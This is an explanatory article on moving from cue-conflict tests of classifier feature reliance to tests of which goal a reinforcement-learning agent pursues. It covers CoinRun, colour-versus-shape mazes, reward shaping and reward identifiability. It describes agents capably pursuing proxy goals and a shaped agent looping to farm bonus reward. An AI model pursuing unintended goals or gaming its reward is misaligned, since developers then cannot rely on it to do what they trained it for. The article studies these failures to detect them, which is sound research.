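# From testing which feature a classifier uses to testing which goal an agent pursues

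## How tests of feature reliance work and what they assume

A test of feature reliance measures how much a machine-learning model's output depends on a given property of its input. Most such tests concern classifiers, models that take an input such as a photograph and return one label from a fixed list. Many properties occur together in the photographs on which developers train a classifier. For example, a cat nearly always has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur. A classifier that uses only the fur may label ordinary photographs about as well as one that uses only the outline, so a tester cannot tell them apart by accuracy alone. To distinguish them, the tester can use a cue-conflict test, which involves making an input in which the two properties point to different labels and recording which label the classifier returns.

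A similar ambiguity arises with agents, which are systems that act over many steps, such as a program that plays a video game or a language model that uses software tools. An agent may do well in training because it pursues the goal its developers rewarded, or because it pursues another goal that happened to call for the same behaviour. An obvious test is to put the two goals in conflict and observe what the agent does. How much of the classifier method applies to agents depends on its assumptions, which researchers have examined most closely for the conflict between shape and texture in images.

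### The cue-conflict test

The standard version of the test comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). Geirhos and colleagues studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common type of image classifier, trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. One view held that such networks recognise objects by their outlines, another that they rely mostly on surface pattern. Tests with silhouettes or line drawings did not settle the question, because although the networks were far less accurate than people, they had never seen line drawings in training and might have failed on any unfamiliar kind of picture. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted more natural-looking images that contained both outline and surface pattern.

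They collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 everyday categories, and kept only pictures that all four networks under test labelled correctly. If a network cannot recognise a picture of elephant skin alone, its failure to answer "elephant" for a cat with elephant skin is not evidence that it relies more on shape than on texture. They then used a style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture with the surface pattern of another, to produce 1,280 hybrids, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded 80 hybrids from the analysis because their shape and texture came from the same category and so did not conflict.

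The score uses only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Human observers had a shape bias of 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and the other three networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 design on ImageNet photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. Its shape bias rose to 81%, so the preference for texture came largely from the training data and not from the network's design.

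Suppose a classifier labels 200 conflict images, giving the shape label for 60, the texture label for 100 and some other label for 40. Its shape bias is 60 / (60 + 100), or 37.5%. The formula leaves out the 40 other labels, a fifth of the data. A much worse classifier that gave 6 shape labels, 10 texture labels and 184 labels matching neither would also score 37.5%.

Researchers still use the ratio. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that began blurred, pale and low in contrast and grew sharper during training, roughly as an infant's eyesight does. They reported a shape bias of 0.90 to 0.94 for the most shape-oriented version, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for typical networks.

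Language researchers have a related tool called the contrast set. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a group of inputs close to an existing test item, usually with a different correct label. Experts create these inputs by making small edits to the item by hand. If a caption correctly describes two dogs face to face, changing "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three" makes it false. A model is consistent on the set only if it labels every member correctly. Across the ten datasets edited for the paper, performance fell by as much as 25%. Because the inputs in a contrast set have correct labels, the test reveals errors, whereas a conflict image such as the cat with elephant skin has no correct label and reveals a preference. The paper also points out that failure proves the model's rule is wrong somewhere near the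 item, but success on a finite set of edits cannot prove that the rule is right.

### Disputes over the images and the score

In 2025 and 2026 several groups argued that the shape-bias score is a poor guide to what image classifiers use. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, observed that the supposed texture cues in the test images also carry colour and pieces of outline. This is plausible given how Geirhos and colleagues sourced their textures. For man-made objects they often used pictures of many copies of the object, so a "bottle texture" contains many bottle shapes. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so the texture fills far more of the picture than the shape does. Burgert and colleagues also criticised the human experiments, because participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category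 as a silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Measured shape bias depends a good deal on the image background. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, removed the texture around the object, left the object unchanged, and measured shape bias again in 86 models. Scores rose substantially across the range of models, although the models themselves had not changed.

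Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shape or the texture in the original images. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If people cannot agree on what the texture is, it is hard to say what a network is relying on when it gives the texture label.

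Another objection is that shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network gets either cue right. A network that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture right on 2% has the same shape bias, 80%, as a network that gets them right on 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues showed that this can mislead in practice. They compressed networks by storing their numbers with fewer bits, which made the networks worse at recognising objects. On the original conflict images, shape preference rose as compression increased. On a cleaner set of images, with each cue scored separately, the networks became less sensitive to both shape and texture.

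Doshi and colleagues addressed the same problem with an absolute measure of shape recognition. They generated pairs of images in which the same 16 square patches are arranged to depict, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. Both images have the same local texture, and a model scores only if it labels both correctly, which guessing achieves less than 2% of the time. Across the 86 models, this score correlated only moderately with shape bias (r = 0.64). Training on repainted photographs, the method that had raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, greatly increased shape bias but barely improved the new score. A model's shape bias can rise simply because the model has become worse at using texture.

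The measured shape bias also depends on which answers the test permits. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 labels, but the test considers only 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and rabbit is not one of the 16, the test records its answer as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that, on average, CNNs gave the correct shape label for 4% of conflict images and the correct texture label for 21% when all labels counted. When the list was restricted, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same networks and images, the formula therefore gives a shape bias of 16% with all labels and 40% with the restricted list.

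Their replacement has 6,000 images from 20 categories, half recognisable mainly by shape and half mainly by texture, and each image carries a single cue. The score is the average of one divided by the correct label's rank in the model's ranking of all labels, so a correct label in second place earns 1/2 and one in hundredth place earns 1/100. By this measure, ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, which amounts to no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original images. Kim and colleagues regard this as a more precise measurement of the same preference, which is debatable because the two cues no longer appear together in one image. The new test measures how well a network classifies images using each cue alone, so the cue it would follow in a conflict has to be inferred from the two results.

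### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature in an ordinary photograph, without setting it in conflict with another, and measured how much accuracy the classifier kept. To disrupt shape, they cut the photograph into tiles and shuffled them, using a 3-by-3 grid for the overall outline and a 6-by-6 grid for local parts. To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but preserves edges. People and networks saw the same 800 photographs.

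| What the change suppressed | Accuracy kept by ResNet-50 | Accuracy kept by people |
|---|---|---|
| Texture | 80% | 98% |
| Overall shape | 83% | 97% |
| Local shape | 28% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. This dependence varied with the training method and data. A ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy when they disrupted local shape, and networks trained on satellite images depended much more on texture.

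Less than a year later, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged this conclusion in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They argued that a drop in accuracy depends on both how much the classifier used the feature and how much information about the category the operation destroyed. Shuffling 36 tiles may destroy more of this information than smoothing does. To put operations on one scale, they described each image by a set of hand-designed measurements and computed a ratio J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. Their damage index is 1 − J(altered images) / J(clean images), which is 0 when the categories remain as separable as before. They compared blurring, which removes texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at equal values of the index. All five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blurring,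 which again indicated that they relied more on texture than on shape.

The principle is sound, but matching alone does not explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced tile shuffling with warping. In their pilot, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept less accuracy under blurring (64%) than under warping (72%), and three of the other four CNNs also kept less under blurring. Some of the disagreement with Burgert and colleagues probably comes from using warping instead of shuffling.

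Jiang and colleagues distinguish cue preference, which is the cue a classifier follows when two disagree, from feature reliance, which is how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue. ResNet-50 followed texture in 78% of the conflict cases that Geirhos and colleagues counted, and it kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues smoothed texture away. These results are compatible because a classifier can follow one cue whenever two conflict and still manage fairly well without it. Similarly, a test that places two goals in conflict can show which one an agent follows without showing how much each goal matters the rest of the time.

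### Agents and their goals

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a maze that illustrates the basic terms for describing agents. The maze is an 8-by-8 grid with walls and a goal object, such as a red cross. The state is the situation at a given moment, here the positions of the walls, the object and the agent. An action is a move up, down, left or right. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, here a neural network that receives a picture of the maze and selects a move. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run.

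The reward is a number that the developers attach to what happens at each step. Brown and Young give +1 for the move that reaches the goal object, which ends the run, and −0.1 for every other move, and they stop any run after 200 steps. The return is the total reward of a run. An agent that reaches the object on its sixth move has a return of 5 × (−0.1) + 1 = 0.5, while one that never reaches it ends on −20. Many researchers count later rewards for less, by multiplying each step's reward by one more power of a number γ between 0 and 1:

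return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, reaching the object on the third move gives a return of −0.1 − 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.62. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy over many runs to raise the return.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. The best-known example is from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They also built a maze that sets an object's colour against its shape, which is close to a conflict image. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces the problem to a proxy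 goal, which rewards much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but different behaviour afterwards.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. Otherwise, the failure is one of competence. For example, they took an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order and turned its view upside down. The agent got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a breakdown rather than the pursuit of a different goal. Under their definition, the behaviour only has to amount to performing some task well. The network does not have to represent a goal, let alone have a desire.

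Shah and colleagues also describe classifiers and agents in the same terms. Both are functions from inputs to outputs. A classifier maps images to labels, and an agent maps states (or histories of observations) to actions. In both cases, two functions can agree on the training data but differ elsewhere, and training may not determine which one is learned. In this respect, the agent that runs past the coin resembles the network that calls a cat an elephant. One might therefore conclude that the same test will work for both.

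### Four assumptions of the classifier test

The test on images relies on four conditions, and an agent puts each of them in doubt.

*The tester chooses every input.* Geirhos and colleagues fixed their conflict images in advance, so a network's answer to one image did not affect which image came next. In a maze, the tester chooses the layout and the starting point, but the agent's actions then help determine which states it reaches. Two agents that start in the same square may soon face different choices.

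*One input gives one output.* A network returns one answer per picture, and the tester counts the answers. A run in Brown and Young's maze can contain 200 actions, most of which are steps toward a destination, so the tester must first decide what about the run counts as its answer.

*The tester can match each possible output to a cue.* For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the tester counts "cat" as a shape response, "elephant" as a texture response and any other label as neither. The dispute over label lists shows that this matching needs care even with pictures. It is harder with an agent, because a move such as "left" doesn't correspond to any particular goal. The same move may lead towards the coin in one level and away from it in the next, or towards two candidate goals at once.

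*Testers infer that a classifier's output depends on some feature of its input.* If a network relies on texture, its label changes when the texture changes, and a tester can check this by changing the texture. Attributing a goal to an agent is a claim about what its actions are for. If a tester moves a wall, an agent that seeks a coin will take another route, so its actions change while its goal stays the same. If the agent walks past the coin, it may be pursuing something else, or it may have failed to recognise the coin or to find a way to reach it, and its actions can be identical in all three cases.

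## Listing candidate goals and checking that behaviour can tell them apart

Geirhos and colleagues took the possible answers to their test from the classifiers' labels. An agent has no such list, so the tester has to list candidate goals the agent may be pursuing, each stated precisely enough to predict what the agent would do in a new level.

Testers often state a candidate goal as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each step according to the state the agent was in, the action it took and the state it reached. They use this rule to work out how an agent with that goal would behave. It does not have to be a rule the developers trained the agent on.

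In a small enough environment, a tester can list every goal of a simple kind. Langosco and colleagues did this for a 20-by-20 grid, with one candidate goal for each accessible square, which gave a reward of 1 for being on that square and 0 anywhere else. Even this list leaves out goals such as "visit two squares in turn" or "keep moving up". The researchers acknowledged that in larger environments it is hard to say which goals to include and how likely each one is, and that the calculation soon becomes infeasible.

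### How the list grew in CoinRun

In CoinRun, the video game in which the agent ran past the coin, the agent starts at the left of each level. Touching the coin earns 10 points and ends the run, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin next to the end wall. The obvious candidate goal, "reach the coin", no longer fit the agent's behaviour once they placed the coin at random, so they needed another.

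An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident. To allow for this, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often a policy that ignored the coin would miss it. The trained agent missed the coin less often than that, so the coin may have influenced it somewhat, though not enough to make the agent usually go to it.

"Reach the end of the level" is still ambiguous, because the end of a level has a tall wall and is also the point furthest to the right. An agent that seeks the wall and an agent that simply moves right behave alike in ordinary levels, since the wall stops them both. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs where the agent reached this wall, it went through and kept moving right.

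| Level | "Reach the coin" | "Reach the end wall" | "Move right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall, as in training | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the right-hand end | Runs to the right-hand end |
| End wall that the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stops at the wall | Goes through the wall |

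How strongly this counts against the wall goal depends on how the tester defines it. An agent rewarded for every step it spends touching the wall should stay there, but one rewarded only on first contact loses nothing by going through the wall afterwards. Even so, an agent with no preference would be unlikely to leave in the same direction 114 times, so "move right" is the better explanation. Other candidates, such as "get as far as possible from the start", predict the same result. Langosco and colleagues accepted that other goals might also fit the agent's behaviour, since they only needed to show that it was capably pursuing something other than the coin. A tester who wants to identify the goal needs to test further.

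A network's value estimate can be a misleading guide to the goal its policy pursues. The CoinRun network outputs a policy, which chooses the moves, and an estimate of the return still to come, which guides training. Langosco and colleagues compared the estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical run with the passable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent kept going. A tester relying on the estimate would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall and predicted the wrong behaviour, because the policy was to move right.

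The training levels are a better source of candidates. Langosco and colleagues expect proxy goals to be easier to learn than the intended goal, perhaps because they depend on a simpler feature or offer rewards more often. A tester can look for candidates by listing what was true whenever the agent received the reward. In CoinRun, four such facts each suggest a candidate: the agent was touching a coin, it was next to a wall, it was further right than it had ever been, and the run was about to end.

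A further check is to break one of these coincidences during training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test. This suggests the original agent ignored the coin because its training levels had never separated the coin from the end of the level, not because this kind of network cannot find a coin elsewhere. The share needed can be higher. In one of the mazes in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, ordinary training kept producing the wrong goal until about 10% of levels separated it from the intended one.

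### When a level distinguishes two goals

Each of the CoinRun tests used levels in which two candidates called for different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines such levels formally. Take two goals, A and B, and let V_A(π) be the average return of policy π in the level when goal A supplies the rewards. For a margin C of zero or more, the level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for B falls short of the best possible return on A by more than C:

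V_A(π) < max V_A − C, for some π that maximises V_B

The shortfall is the policy's regret on A. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for B is also optimal for A.

A level can be non-distinguishing even when the two goals reward reaching different places. Suppose a mouse stands at one end of a corridor, with cheese three moves away and the far corner of the maze six moves away in the same direction. Goal A gives 1 point for first reaching the cheese, goal B gives 1 point for first reaching the corner, and γ is 0.9. The shortest route to the corner crosses the cheese on the third move, which earns 0.9² = 0.81 on goal A, the most that any policy can earn. The same route is therefore optimal for both goals, so seeing the mouse run over the cheese does not help the tester choose between them.

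This assumes that the run continues after the mouse eats the cheese. In the paper's version of this maze game, eating the cheese ends the run. The mouse in the corridor could then never reach the corner, so every policy would score 0 on goal B and count as optimal for it. That includes standing still, which also scores 0 on goal A. The level is therefore distinguishing for any C below 0.81, but it is useless as a test, because every move is equally good for a mouse whose only goal is to reach the corner, and such a mouse may well eat the cheese.

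The problem arises because the definition requires only that *some* policy optimal for B does badly on A. That suits the paper's purpose of identifying levels where training could discourage the pursuit of B, but a tester needs *every* policy optimal for B to do badly on A. Suppose the cheese is three moves to the mouse's left and the corner is three moves to its right. If the mouse pursues B, it goes right first. It might then turn back and reach the cheese on the ninth move, earning 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43 on goal A, or stay in the corner and earn nothing. Its regret on A is at least 0.38 either way, so this level meets the stricter requirement if the margin is 0.3.

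The order of the two goals in a check also matters. In the first corridor, if the run continues past the cheese, a mouse that pursues A may stop once it has eaten and so score 0 on B. Stopping at the cheese is therefore evidence against B, but running on to the corner is compatible with both goals. A tester should check each pair of candidates in both directions, which takes 6 checks for 3 candidates and 90 for 10, though one level may settle many of them. The checks are easy to compute in a maze. A standard algorithm finds the number of moves d in the shortest path to the cheese, and the best return on goal A is then γ^(d−1).

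### Differences that the right environment can reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour, has long faced the tester's problem that different reward functions can fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides this ambiguity into two kinds. Experimental unidentifiability means that two reward functions both fit the behaviour seen so far, but behaviour in some other environment would tell them apart. Representational unidentifiability means that no environment would tell them apart, because they express the same incentives in different numbers.

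They illustrated the first kind with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, is also rewarding but less so, and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls shows which is true. In one rearranged maze, the agent's route shows that y has some value. In another, the agent settles at y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If γ is 0.9 and the distances are exactly 4 and 11 steps, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of what x is worth.

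Amin and Singh proved that a tester with complete control over where each action leads could remove all of this ambiguity with few environments. The number needed to recover the rewards of d states to within ε grows only as log(d/ε). The tester first makes the agent choose between pairs of states, and finds the best and worst states by elimination. In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The tester infers the state's reward from the odds at which the agent switches. The tester can run this search for all states at once and halve the uncertainty with every new environment, so ten environments narrow each reward to about a thousandth of the full range.

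An agent's behaviour in a single environment can leave much of its goal undetermined. In their simulations, Amin and Singh used a 10-by-10 grid in which one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They ran standard inference on each of 100 mazes separately, with various settings. Even the best combination of maze and settings gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square.

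These proofs assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment, but a trained network may fail in a maze unlike those it has seen. Experiments also cannot rule out that an agent is indifferent to everything, because every action is optimal for such an agent. Amin and Singh set this case aside, and a tester has little choice but to do the same.

### Differences that no environment can reveal

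The simplest differences between goals that behaviour cannot reveal are in the units of reward. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Amin and Singh showed that adding the same amount to every state's reward doesn't either, provided that runs never end. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are then equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In Brown and Young's maze, by contrast, each move has a reward of −0.1 and reaching the object ends the run. Adding 0.2 to every step would raise the reward for each move to 0.1. An agent could then collect 20 points by wandering for all 200 steps, so it would no longer have any reason to reach the object.

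A larger family of hidden differences appears once rewards can depend on the step from one state to the next. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found it while studying reward shaping, which means giving a learner extra rewards as guidance. In a lecture of the same title on that paper, Klassen (2016) illustrates how easily shaping can go wrong. A bicycle has to pass through four places in a row to reach a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point for each move between places. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every move forward. The bicycle now gains 2 points when it moves forward and still loses 1 when it moves back, so it can go back and forth forever, gaining a point each time, without reaching the goal.

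The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 points for every move back. Going forward and back then loses 2 points in total, as it did before the bonus was added. Every run from the first place to the goal earns 9 extra points, whatever route the bicycle takes, so the bonus cannot affect which route is best.

Ng, Harada and Russell's general version gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. For a step from s to s′, the added reward is

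F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this cannot change behaviour, consider a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Discounting the added rewards in the usual way gives

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on along the run. Only the first potential survives. (If the run ends, the final state must have a potential of 0. If it never ends, discounting shrinks the last term towards 0.) This leaves

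new return = old return − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions cannot change where it started, so every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. Mediocre policies also keep their places, so watching an imperfect agent does not reveal the difference either.

So some candidates don't need separate entries on the list. Suppose one candidate for CoinRun is "10 points for the coin", and another adds a bonus for approaching the coin and a matching penalty for retreating, in the form of F. No level can distinguish the two, even though the second sounds like a different motive.

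A bonus for moving right may look like shaping, but it can be a different goal. Suppose, without discounting, that an agent gains 1 point per step right, loses 1 per step left, and keeps the total when the run ends. Stopping at a 10-point coin 20 steps from the start earns 10 + 20 = 30 points, while running past it to a wall at step 60 earns 60. With true shaping, the final step would subtract the accumulated bonus, leaving 10 points for the coin and 0 for the wall. Moving the coin away from the wall therefore distinguishes an agent that pursues the uncancelled bonus from one that pursues the coin.

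Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that apart from rescaling, any change to the rewards that does not have the form of F can alter the best policy in some environment. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) point out that the proof assumes the environment's dynamics can take any form. A tester who can only move walls and coins may therefore be unable to reveal some differences that someone free to change the dynamics could.

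The cancellation also requires the γ in F to match the agent's discounting. Amin and Singh let the discount vary between environments, which is one reason shaping is not among their hidden differences. A tester usually cannot vary a trained network's discount.

### How much a fixed environment leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions remain possible when an observer has unlimited data from one environment. A perfectly optimal agent's behaviour shows only which actions are best in each state, so it is compatible with every reward function that makes the same actions best. This set is much larger than the one that shaping and rescaling produce.

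An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more, provided that it makes worse mistakes less often. Skalse and colleagues considered an agent that chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage). The advantage is the action's expected return minus that of the best action, and β sets how strongly the agent favours better actions. If the observer knows β, the agent's choices determine the reward function up to two changes. One is shaping. The other is moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without altering the average. For example, if a slippery square sends the agent left or right with equal probability, a reward of 1 for either outcome has the same effect as a reward of 2 for left and 0 for right. If the observer does not know β, the choices also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, because doubling the rewards and halving β produces the same behaviour.

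Skalse and Abate (2024) later proved a matching result for complete rankings in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive rescaling and this redistribution between outcomes. Two candidate goals that differ only in these ways are interchangeable as long as the environment's dynamics stay the same.

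Reward functions that fit the same behaviour may stop being interchangeable when the dynamics change. If an outcome never happens in the original environment, its reward can take any value without affecting behaviour there. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a change in dynamics alters the result of an action, a reward function that perfectly fitted the old behaviour can assign any average reward to that action. In ordinary CoinRun levels, no agent could get past the end wall, so the reward for being beyond it could have been large, zero or negative. Even unlimited runs in those levels would not have shown which. Langosco and colleagues had to build a passable wall to find out what the agent would do at one.

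## Building an environment in which the candidate goals conflict

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze. The candidate goals "reach the yellow object" and "reach the line" fit this training equally well. In the test mazes, they replaced the yellow line with a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match either the colour or the shape but not both.

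The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs where it had to cross the red line to get there. Both objects appeared at random spots, so a habit like moving right in CoinRun cannot explain the preference. Langosco and colleagues concluded that the agent had generalised by colour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in more than 10 million runs. The preference for the gem reappeared, but it depended on the colours used and on chance events in training.

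### Whether the agent can see both objects

Ramanauskas and Şimşek first found a flaw in the original test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 for the network. In the largest mazes, each square is then only two or three pixels wide, and a thin object can vanish. In a sample of 100 levels, the line was invisible in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

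Poor visibility could account for a good part of the 89%, though probably not all of it. As a rough estimate, if the two objects vanish independently, only the gem is visible in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of levels, both are visible in another 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. If an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, and chooses each equally often when it sees both or neither, it reaches the gem first in 40 + 20 + 5 = 65% of runs.

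The objects also differed in unintended ways. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line contained a few yellow pixels, much as the texture pictures in the image tests contained pieces of outline.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used only 5-by-5 mazes, in which both shapes stayed visible after the image was shrunk. The small mazes also cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, which made it practical to train hundreds. A tester should always inspect the image the network receives, because a level that looks fair at full size may not be fair after shrinking.

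Some robots need this check in more than one place. *RoboView-Bias* (2025) examined a robot agent, MOKA, in which a vision-language model plans the task and a separate detector finds the objects. The two perceived colour differently in 17.78% of cases.

### How the preference depended on the colours

In the main experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, varying only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the levels it trains on. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 held-out levels and recorded which object it reached first.

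Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured ability separately, by the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object. A trained agent took about 4 steps and an agent moving at random took 96. An agent that takes 4 steps and reaches each object half the time can navigate but has no preference, whereas if an agent takes 90 steps, its choices are weak evidence of its goal. The average can mislead because a run lasts up to 500 steps. An agent that takes 4 steps in 60% of levels and gets stuck in the rest averages about 202, although its median is 4. Ramanauskas and Şimşek rarely saw this pattern, but reporting the median as well would reveal it.

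Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and remained capable. Several were just as capable but had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their ability to navigate. The goal "reach the yellow object" does not predict these differences, since none of the lines is yellow.

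Their proposed explanation is based on how the network receives colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is bright in the red and green channels and absent from the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. Against a black background, the channel it uses determines which test objects it can see.

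| Channel the agent uses | Yellow gem | Red line | Green line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Visible | Visible | Invisible |
| Green | Visible | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that uses the green channel goes to the gem when the other object is a red line, because it cannot see the line. The original mazes had textured backgrounds with more of some colours than others, which may have led most agents to use the same channel. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more similar. When the choice was between a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

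If the green channel drives the choice, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), so the channel explains much of the behaviour but not all. A yellow gem and a green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent using only that channel would have no reason to prefer the line. Agents that preferred the line had probably also learned something about shape.

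Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line was visible only in the red channel. They expected these agents to behave alike. When the agents were then given a yellow line and a red gem, both fully bright in the red channel, about half pursued the line and half the gem. They could not explain this split.

A test with one pair of objects therefore cannot establish that an agent follows colour over shape. The original result could also reflect a preference for gems over lines, or for objects bright in two colour channels over objects bright in one. A tester needs to try several values of each cue in many combinations.

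Brown and Young did this with 24 objects, made from four colours and six shapes. They ran each of their 298 agents 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs, and recorded how often the agent reached the first object, the second or neither. Their red, green and blue each use a single channel, which avoids the overlap between yellow and red. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, the reverse of the 2022 result.

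The answer still depended on the particular shape. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. An agent's earlier learning doesn't simply determine its preference either. In *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017), an agent that had learned eight shape words and eight colour words still tended to match an unfamiliar word to an object's colour.

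### Distance and accidental contact

An agent may also choose an object because it is closer. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with cheese always near the top-right corner of the maze. They tested it with the cheese elsewhere, and kept 5,239 runs in mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time.

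Mini and colleagues found that the agent was less likely to pursue the cheese when it was further away, whether measured in steps or in a straight line. The straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps, although it does not affect the return. A fair level should therefore put both objects at the same distance by both measures.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek placed their objects at random, which favours neither object over many levels but makes the result harder to interpret. An agent that reaches the gem in 60% of runs may slightly prefer gems at any distance, or it may strongly prefer gems but go to a line when the line is much closer. A tester can measure the preference at equal distances, then move one object further away to see how many extra steps the agent will take to reach it.

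The agent can also step on one object on its way to the other. In a maze with dead ends, one object may block the only route to the other. Langosco and colleagues excluded runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem, while Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed the maze generator so that it produced no dead ends. This prevented forced contact, but the agent could still touch an object by accident, and because touching either object ended the run, that contact was counted as a choice.

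To estimate how often an agent steps on one object by accident on its way to another, the researchers tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of runs, so they treated reaching an object first in 80% of runs as a full preference for it.

The same figure can correct results between the extremes. Let p be the share of runs in which the agent heads for the gem, and c the chance that it steps on the other object first. It reaches the gem first either by heading there without an accident or by heading for the line and stepping on the gem:

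observed share = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)c

Solving for p gives

p = (observed share − c) / (1 − 2c)

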